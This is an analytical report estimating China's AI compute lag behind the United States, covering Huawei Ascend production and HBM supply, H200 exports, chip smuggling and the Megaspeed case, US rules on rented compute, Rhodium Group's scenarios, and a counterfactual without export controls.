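Epoch AI's model allocates 75% of CXMT's HBM to Huawei in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. Huawei also gets all the HBM from XMC, a manufacturer that produces a tenth as much as CXMT. After accounting for losses in stacking and packaging, Epoch AI estimates 240,000 Ascend 950DTs for 2026, or about three for each memory wafer that goes to Huawei.

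The other 1.26 million chips in its estimate use other memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung stockpile from 2024 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

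The last column counts each 950 as half an H100 and each 910C as 0.8 of one, which reproduces the published total. Chips with foreign HBM provide about 43% of Huawei's computing power in 2026, and chips with Chinese HBM provide only 14%. The rest comes from the 950PR, which probably uses memory related to the low-power memory in phones.

The smuggling estimate is the weakest input. Analysts suspect two Samsung distributors of selling restricted memory to China, and Epoch AI counts any unusual rise in their revenue as smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte, a result it calls highly speculative. The estimate also affects the 910C row, because Epoch AI assumes that smuggled memory in 2025 saved enough stockpiled memory to make 150,000 of those chips.

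### Checks on the 1.5 million chips

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but an earlier plan was much smaller. In late 2025, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips. Huawei may have raised its target since, or the 1.5 million figure may be too high.

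Huawei's revenue gives some reason to doubt that it will make 1.5 million chips in 2026. It expects about $12 billion from AI processors that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That is $8,000 per chip, far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI considers a reasonable price for the 950DT. The same calculation for 2025 gives about $9,400, so either most Ascend chips are cheap or the chip counts for both years are too high. If Huawei made only half as many chips in 2026, its lag in output would grow by about 0.7 years.

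SMIC could probably make enough logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of dies a month, while SMIC's advanced capacity reaches 60,000 in 2026. Even CSIS's much lower figures, under 20,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield, would be enough. Because the 950's dies are smaller, about 130 fit on a wafer, and the yield rises to 38% if defects fall at random. With two dies per chip and a quarter of the packages failing, each wafer provides about 19 chips, compared with six 910Cs. Huawei's 1.07 million 950s would then take about 4,700 wafers a month, or more if SMIC's newer process has worse yields.

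Production time limits Huawei's chip supply more than capacity does. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of its logic wafer to the finished chip, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. A wafer that SMIC starts after April therefore can't become a finished chip the same year, so Huawei can't respond quickly to a surge in orders. In September 2026, Huawei shelved a global rollout because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

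### Output from Chinese memory alone

The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. This model excludes stockpiled and smuggled memory, as well as chips like the 950PR. In it, Huawei's output rises from about 0.12 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028, while Nvidia's rises from 23 million to nearly 100 million. Huawei's output is therefore about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028.

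Two factors multiply to produce the gap:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Combined gap in computing power | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

In 2026 Huawei's main problem is the shortage of memory. By 2028 CXMT and XMC should be making far more of it. That will help Huawei, but each gigabyte will add only a ninth as much computing power as it would for Nvidia. Huawei's smaller memory supply and its lower computing power per gigabyte will then be about equally large disadvantages.

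The combined gap halves in two years. If it kept halving at that pace, Huawei would need another 13 years after 2028 to catch up.

The ninefold figure is less certain than the others because it depends on Rubin Ultra, an Nvidia chip whose design is still changing. Early reports put its memory at a terabyte, but Nvidia has since considered as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce. The model uses 256 GB. If Nvidia put 512 GB in each chip, the same memory supply would be enough for half as many chips, and the 2028 gap would shrink to roughly 50-fold. With a terabyte, it would be about 25-fold. Epoch AI says the gap exceeds 20-fold even at the extremes of its uncertainty ranges.

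Huawei's faster roadmap does not ease the memory shortage, and the 960DT could make it worse. The chip has three times the memory of the 96 GB version of the 950DT assumed in the model for 2026, but only twice the speed, so each gigabyte would yield a third less computing power.

The 960PR may help more. Its memory has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth, which suggests that Huawei may again avoid HBM. The model did not include such a chip because the roadmap available at the time did not indicate one. If Huawei made 750,000 960PRs in 2028 without HBM, its output would rise from about 1 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, still under 2% of Nvidia's.

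### Extreme smuggling and an optimistic 2030

Epoch AI also tested a 2028 scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output would then reach about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI calls the scenario implausible.

The estimate for 2030 is only a rough calculation. It assumes that Chinese manufacturers start processing 2 million memory wafers a month, well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. China would then have 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which is 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

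That comparison overstates Huawei's position because it assumes Nvidia's output doesn't grow for two years. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.1-fold a year, it would reach about 430 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and Huawei's share would be 3% to 4%, no higher than in 2026. The calculation also assumed that the Ascend 980 would reach 16 petaflops at 4 bits, or about 8 at 8 bits. Huawei now plans 28 petaflops at 4 bits and 7.2 at 8 bits. Since H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, the new roadmap lowers Huawei's 2030 figure by about a tenth, even though the chip would be faster at 4 bits.

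Nvidia's past output, including roughly 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, turns each case into a lag:

| Case | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | When Nvidia's yearly output passed that level | Lag at year-end (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 0.88 million | November 2023 | 3.1 |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 0.12 million | Before the end of 2022 | More than 4 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | End of 2023 | 5 |
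| 2028, with extreme smuggling | 11 million | Early 2026 | 3 |
| 2030, optimistic case | 12 to 18 million | During 2026 | 4.3 to 4.8 |

"Around four years" is a fair summary of this range, but the lag in output is not constant. It grows between 2026 and 2028 if Huawei loses its supply of foreign memory, because Chinese HBM will only just have replaced it by then. The lag for single chips is closer to constant.

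### Why the lag stays flat while the ratio grows

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in 4-bit speed per chip to grow from 6.75-fold to about 17.5-fold in 2027, although the lag stays at three to four years. The ratio can grow because it depends on how much Nvidia's chips improved during those years. If Huawei stays four years behind, a 6.75-fold gap means that Nvidia's chips improved 1.6-fold a year, and a 17.5-fold gap means 2.0-fold a year.

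Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, is an unusually large step up. It reaches 35 petaflops at 4 bits, 2.6 times the speed of the B300 and 17.5 times that of Huawei's Ascend 950. If Rubin Ultra is twice as fast as Rubin, it would also be 17.5 times as fast as the Ascend 960 that Huawei originally planned.

A ratio of 17.5 looks too high for most of 2027 under Huawei's accelerated roadmap. The 960DT would cut Rubin's lead to 8.75-fold early in the year, and the 960PR would cut it to 4.4-fold in the third quarter, at least for prefill. Rubin Ultra may not widen the gap again soon, because it is only slightly faster than Rubin in the model's central estimate and the larger Rubin Ultra systems have reportedly slipped to 2028. If Huawei delivers on time, the ratio at 4 bits could be smaller at the end of 2027 than it is now.

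### Memory bandwidth and large systems

Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. In 2026, Huawei gets slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM than Nvidia. The 950DT may also match the B300 in bandwidth per dollar, if it costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000. For a company that mainly runs chatbots, Huawei's main disadvantage would then be that it cannot supply enough chips.

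To make up for weak chips, Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Xu claimed the SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia system due in late 2026. But a SuperPoD takes up 160 cabinets, and its 8-bit speed equals about 23 Nvidia racks with B200s. The 950DTs in the 2026 estimate would be enough for only 39 SuperPoDs.

The connections between chips matter as much as the number of chips. Inside an Nvidia rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, but the speed drops ninefold once data leaves the rack. Huawei's SuperPoD joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. It has no single sharp drop in speed, but distant chips have to share links that may be congested. The design suits models that send many tiny messages between chips, such as those that divide their work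 among many specialised parts. Outsiders cannot judge well how the SuperPoD would handle other work, because Huawei has not published how much data can cross the whole system at once.

Larger systems may narrow the gap in useful performance by raising the share of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents that customers use, but they do not increase the number of chips. AsiaOne reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, but the company did not say how many chips the systems contain.

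### Software

When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia chips. By April 2026, DeepSeek had optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips, and Alibaba and Tencent offered it within hours of release, according to Tom's Hardware. This is good evidence that Huawei's hardware can run models, but not that it can train them.

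The size of Huawei's developer community is hard to judge. Tom's Hardware reports that CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, has more than four million developers. But AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 Huawei counted 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips. The larger figure probably includes many people who rarely or never use the software.

Better software could change the comparison faster than new chips could. SemiAnalysis measured nearly five times as much output from the same Nvidia system with one program for running models as with another. If Huawei found even a twofold gain that Nvidia had already made, Huawei's lag in useful output would shrink by most of a year.

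### Stacked logic from 2030

For the next decade, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and some signals travel a shorter distance. Huawei starts with phone processors in 2026 and plans to use the technique in an AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030. By 2031 it wants to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process.

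AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and run hotter. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. In a two-layer stack, both dies would work about half the time for phone chips and between 1% and 2% of the time for the large dies.

This example is probably too pessimistic. The Ascend 950's dies are half that size. At the same defect rate, about 35% of them would work, so roughly one stack in eight would have two good layers. Huawei could raise that share by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones. Much of the bonding equipment is also outside the export controls.

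Even so, stacking is unlikely to put Huawei ahead by 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, on a 1.6 nm process. Feynman could have almost four times the transistor density of Huawei's unstacked chips. Huawei's technique offers a way around SMIC's limits, but Nvidia would be using a similar technique two years earlier, with better dies.

### Other Chinese designers

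The estimate covers only Huawei. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others also design AI chips, and in the model they receive a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 35% in 2028. If they got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei, China's output from its own HBM in 2028 would be about 1.5 times Huawei's, or 1.5% of Nvidia's. For 2026, Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI compute production at 80%, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

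Adding these companies would shorten the lag in output by only a few months, and a fair comparison of countries would also have to add chips from Google and other American designers. Neither total includes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent abroad.

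## How many years H200 sales, smuggling and rented chips give back

Estimates based on Chinese production alone overstate the country's shortage of computing power, because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. In his Senate testimony, Feith cited a forecast that the United States would make chips equal to about 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Huawei only 62,000 to 160,000, a gap of 43- to 111-fold. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything Chinese firms can use, and puts the 2027 gap at six- or sevenfold under current policy or a more permissive one.

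If American compute grows 2.3-fold a year, the production gap equals a lag of 4.5 to 5.7 years, and the gap in available compute equals a lag of just over two years. The first gap compares one year's output and the second compares accumulated stocks, but Huawei's compute is about the same small fraction of Nvidia's by either measure, so foreign chips explain most of the difference.

### Three million H200s

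The best-known estimate of how much foreign chips would add to China's compute is McGuire's from December 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China "at least a two-to-three-year boost" in the computing power it could legally acquire. China would get more compute that year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029.

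Unlike most of the figures in this debate, this one is an estimate of delay, because it compares China's path under two policies.

McGuire published his production assumptions, so the result can be roughly reconstructed. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so three million of them equal 3 million H100-equivalents. His high scenario for Huawei converts to about 0.64 million H100-equivalents in 2025, 1.3 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, an increase of roughly 0.7 million a year. If output kept rising in a straight line, Huawei would need another 2.4 years after 2026 to reach 3 million:

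(3 − 1.3) / 0.7 ≈ 2.4 years

Adding the H200s to Huawei's own 1.3 million would raise China's total for 2026 to 4.3 million. On the same straight-line projection, Huawei alone would need more than four years to reach that level. It might get there sooner, because its later chips should be faster, but the calculation shows why McGuire wrote "at least".

He used his high scenario to avoid exaggerating the effect of the exports, because each imported chip equals more years of growth when China can make fewer of its own. In his middle scenario, where Huawei makes half as many chips, three million H200s would equal almost seven years of growth. Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's 2026 output, 0.88 million H100-equivalents, falls between the two scenarios.

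The same exports would shorten China's lag behind the United States by only about 1.2 years. They would multiply the compute China acquired in 2026 by about 3.3, and Nvidia's output has recently grown by that much in 1.2 years. The gain in years is larger when measured against China's own growth, which is slower.

McGuire assumed that the three million chips would be about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026, and that another 4.5 million in 2027 would be about 3%. He considered these shares modest because China had provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Three million H200s would be 13% of the 2026 total by Epoch AI's lower estimate of Nvidia's output.

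He also estimated that splitting the chips equally between Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would give each company 750,000. That would be enough for each to build a data centre almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, the largest operating at the time.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that exporting the maximum the rules allowed would raise China's processing power more than 250% above its projected 2026 level. About 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much processing power as Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, had in March.

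### How many arrived

BIS put the decision into effect on 13 January 2026. Under the new rule, it reviews licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them (IST, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The "very small quantity" he described included chips sent to Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

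The first sizeable deliveries came that summer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August. The United States had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 each. Reaching McGuire's three million would have required thirty companies to buy that maximum.

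H200s for Chinese customers made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that is fewer than 36,000 chips.

The known 20,000 chips are less than 1% of McGuire's three million. By his method, they shortened China's delay by about ten days, compared with two to three years for the full three million. Other companies expected similar shipments after August, but even 100,000 chips would have shortened the delay by only about seven weeks.

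Large later shipments are unlikely to change this. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company would stop shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its forecasts, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). The American approval was still in place, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia could easily do without the sales. It reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

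McGuire's estimate was conditional on three million exports, so their absence does not refute it. But when Washington offered the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, Beijing still let in only small batches. That counts against McGuire's view that China's refusal to import the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of their H200 allowance outside the mainland. According to the Financial Times, the aim was to support domestic chipmakers. Beijing may also have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but a country that only wanted as much compute as possible would have taken the H200s.

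American officials do not seem to have been the main obstacle, at least in the later months. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter. Some of China's shortage in 2026 was therefore Beijing's choice, and analysts should not count it as an effect of American controls.

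### Restricted chips already in China

Smuggling has probably given China far more compute than licensed H200 sales. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*).

If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips would be about 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more computing per watt. If all the chips were B200s drawing about 2 kilowatts each, there would be 750,000, equal to 1.9 million H100s. China's chip designers will together produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so the smuggled chips would equal between one and almost two years of Chinese production at that rate.

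SemiAnalysis bases part of its case on trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it first ships the product. A server made in Taiwan that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures.

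This explains the mismatch but doesn't show that anyone broke the law. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which companies may freely sell to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge both points, but infer from prices that many of the servers contain AI chips. Chinese imports from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for an ordinary server, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

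An average price is indirect evidence and cannot establish which chips a server contains or whether the seller had a licence, although the 20,000 licensed H200s known to have arrived would account for only about $1 billion. Nanos and colleagues call their public sources "infallible", which may be true of the recorded totals but not of the conclusion they draw from them.

The trade figures also support only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 for a server with eight AI chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, equivalent to 200,000 to 600,000 H100s depending on the model. That is roughly a fifth to a third of the total. The rest depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private data, including the data behind its belief that the largest flow comes from the United States. Outsiders cannot check that data.

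A Reuters review of Chinese construction projects found more than $3 billion of computing projects based on restricted Nvidia processors, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). This makes it less likely that Nvidia's chips have disappeared from China, but it doesn't confirm SemiAnalysis's total. Even if all the money went on servers at the same price, it would buy only about 60,000 chips, and planned projects may not have any yet.

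The 1.5-gigawatt estimate is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Even if the true figure were half that, smuggling would have brought in many times more computing power than the licensed sales.

### Megaspeed and the number Huang did not give

The best-documented case of suspected diversion is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia. Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider in late 2023, although it had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Drawing partly on the New York Times, McGuire reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed then signed up Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. The sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was a Singaporean company on paper.

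Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. The Commerce Department had opened an investigation but, according to reports that Rhodium Group summarises, paused it after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them.

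By then the case had become a scandal. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, but soon returned. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had probably learned around 2025 that some Nvidia chips were possibly being smuggled into China. He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not be held responsible for whom his customers sold to.

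Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but Huang gave no number. McGuire considers this the most important question of the hearings because the number would show how much damage the diversion did. It also remains unclear whether Nvidia ignored warning signs about Megaspeed, and whether any of its own customers were likely to divert chips.

The count would also help to separate rented chips from smuggled ones, which analysts can easily confuse. Megaspeed's chips were rented if they stayed in Southeast Asia and Alibaba used them over the internet, but smuggled if someone moved them to China. An analyst who adds an estimate of rented compute to an estimate of smuggled chips may count the same hardware twice. At about $50,000 for each chip and its share of a server, every $1 billion that Megaspeed spent would have bought 20,000 chips, as many as the licensed H200 deliveries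 reported in August.

### The rule on rented compute

Until November 2026, American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but let them rent the same chips in foreign data centres. On 16 November, BIS filed a rule to close this gap, and the rule took effect three days later. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

Under the rule's core provision, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. The same applies if the customers are based in Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or are foreign subsidiaries of companies from any of these places. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips.

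Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s

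The limit is very low for AI. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has more than 100 times as much computing power as the limit allows. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several linked data centres, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

Data centres that already rent out more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS will decide case by case, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many licences it grants.

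The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social media. BIS considers them less dangerous. But the same chips can often run other AI models, so a company with a very large recommendation business may be able to keep a lot of foreign compute. Inspectors would have to check how the company uses it.

A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. A third part makes it harder for unapproved designers to order advanced chips from foreign foundries, which is how Huawei got its dies from TSMC.

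The United States can cut off rented compute, unlike smuggled chips. A chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working whatever BIS does next, but a data centre owner in Malaysia who wants more Nvidia chips has a strong reason to drop a Chinese customer. The rule could therefore reduce the compute that Chinese firms have now, whereas a ban on chip sales only slows its growth. Chinese firms would still keep the models they have already trained.

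### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group modelled two directions American policy could take after the rule. In one, the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting American compute, but only through large American cloud providers. The gap peaks at 7-fold in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 3-fold if China successfully expands its chip production and to 5-fold if it does not.

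In the strict scenario, the government enforces its limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap in 2027 is 12-fold instead of 6-fold. By 2030, the gap grows to 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly, but falls to 5-fold if production grows quickly.

Rhodium expects the 6-fold gap in 2027 without stricter enforcement. The transactional scenario starts slightly higher, at 7-fold, probably because it also closes off smuggling and unregulated rentals. Rhodium considers this necessary for any coherent policy.

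Rhodium gives only ratios. This report converts them to the years in the table with the formula L = ln R / ln g, where L is the lag in years, R is the ratio and g is the yearly growth factor of American compute. The first column of years assumes that American compute grows 2.3-fold a year, as Nvidia's installed compute has since 2019. The second assumes that growth slows to 1.5-fold a year.

| Scenario | Gap | Lag if US compute grows 2.3-fold a year (years) | Lag if it grows 1.5-fold a year (years) |
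|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, no stricter enforcement | 6-fold | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 2027, transactional | 7-fold | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 2027, strict | 12-fold | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 2030, transactional, strong Chinese production | 3-fold | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 2030, transactional, weak Chinese production | 5-fold | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 2030, strict, strong Chinese production | 5-fold | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 2030, strict, weak Chinese production | 17-fold | 3.4 | 7.0 |

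If strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027 without changing the American stock, it must halve the compute available to Chinese firms. Rhodium's model therefore implies that, without strict enforcement, about half of that compute would come from rentals, smuggling and H200 sales. If compute grows 2.3-fold a year, those channels shorten China's lag by ln 2 / ln 2.3, or about 0.8 years.

The delay would be longer than the lag. A Chinese company that loses half its compute has to wait until China's own supply doubles, and that supply may grow more slowly than America's. If it grew 1.7-fold a year, the rate for Huawei's output from 2025 to 2026, the wait would be 1.3 years. Foreign chips would then give China back about ten months in 2027 measured as lag, or about sixteen months measured as delay. Most of that would come from rented and smuggled chips, because licensed H200 sales have been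 small.

By 2030 Chinese production matters as much as American policy. Choosing strict enforcement over the transactional approach adds about 1.5 years to China's lag if domestic production grows slowly, but only 0.6 years if it grows quickly. The lag is 1.9 years under strict enforcement with strong domestic production, and also under permissive rules with weak production.

All of these figures share a flaw, because Rhodium counts American compute by location and Chinese compute by the user's nationality. The American total leaves out data centres that American companies run abroad, which makes the gap look too small. It may also include chips that Chinese firms use, since Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Rhodium could count such a centre in both totals.

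Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a "muddled path" between the two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's technology advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

### The first weeks under the new rule

Sellers and lenders reacted within weeks, as if they expected the strict scenario. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule, according to a Chosun Biz report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

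These reactions may be temporary, because a company unsure of the rules will stop shipments first and apply for licences later. Deliveries could resume if BIS approves many applications.

Chinese companies also show signs of strain. Tencent has delayed an AI model, and Alibaba expects slower growth in its cloud business until 2028. Tencent's delay is weak evidence, because AI companies often delay models for reasons other than a lack of chips. Alibaba's forecast is more informative, since a cloud company that cannot get chips has less computing power to sell. The 2028 date also fits Epoch AI's model, in which Chinese memory does not make up for Huawei's lost foreign supply until then.

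## What China would have had without the controls

Estimating how long the controls have delayed China requires a guess at how much compute it would have had without them, and most people who put a number on China's lag don't make one. Alibaba expects slower growth in its cloud business until 2028, but it can only guess how fast that business would have grown with free access to Nvidia's chips. Some people still credit the controls with holding China back. Feith told the Senate that China's AI chips were falling further behind "thanks in significant part" to them. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* calls the limits on chipmaking tools "highly effective" and points to how few AI chips China makes. But China also made few before the controls. Nvidia then had about 90% of the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West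 on compute*.

### Miller's China without controls

Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, describes a China without the controls in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In his scenario, SMIC receives its first EUV machine in 2019 and then buys many more. The Chinese government responds by investing more public money. SMIC becomes a far larger producer of advanced AI chips than Samsung, Intel or anyone else except TSMC. Western companies invest less because they expect Chinese competition to drive down profits. Better tools also help CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, progress towards advanced HBM.

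Miller did not convert this into years. In an interview that month, he said SMIC was five to six years behind TSMC, according to TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025). His scenario therefore implies a delay of at most five to six years, which assumes SMIC would otherwise have caught up with TSMC. As a runner-up, SMIC could still have been a year or two behind, which would make the delay shorter.

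The safest assumption is that SMIC would have received its first EUV machine, since the Dutch government had already licensed the sale. A large fleet is less certain. ASML's list from June 2026 adds up to only 340 EUV machines worldwide, including retired ones, and SMIC would have had to compete for them with TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

SMIC would also have had to use EUV machines well. Intel could buy them throughout this period, but it sold its first processors made with them only at the end of 2023, four years after EUV chips reached the market. Samsung had them too, yet SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* says Huawei's 2023 phone processor came close to its rivals partly because Samsung's yield was poor and SMIC's was good. SMIC's engineers might therefore have done better than Intel's, but the machines alone would not have made SMIC second in the world.

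China created national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. Because the state also spent heavily under the controls, Miller's scenario depends less on extra money than on SMIC getting more for its money by buying the best machines instead of finding ways to do without them.

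Miller says little about customers, which may be the weakest part of the scenario. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 in 2019, but in 2020 the United States barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips, so Huawei now depends on SMIC. Without any controls, Huawei would probably still order from TSMC. Its AI chips would be better than they are now, and SMIC would not have its most important customer. SMIC becomes the second-largest maker of AI chips only if the TSMC ban stays in place or Beijing pushes Chinese designers to use a domestic foundry.

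The fall in Western investment would shorten China's lag by slowing the leaders. It would not make China reach a given level of compute any sooner, so it does not count as part of the delay.

### SMIC's lag before and after the controls

Foundry dates, including CSIS's for the first 7 nm phones, offer a rough check on Miller's scenario.

| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag (years) | Recent controls that could have slowed SMIC |
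|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 | None |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2022 (mining chips), 2023 (phones) | 4 to 5 | EUV block, weak limits on tools from December 2020, October 2022 rules |
| 5 nm class | 2020 | 2025 or 2026 (Patel's forecast) | 5 to 6 if the forecast is right | EUV block, October 2022 rules and later tightening |

SMIC was four years behind before the EUV block could have affected it. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips with DUV machines, so the lack of EUV should not have held SMIC back much there either. The 5 nm process is the first real test of the block's effect, because TSMC used EUV for it. In spring 2025, ITIF wrote that SMIC was reportedly close to making 5 nm chips, which fits Patel's forecast.

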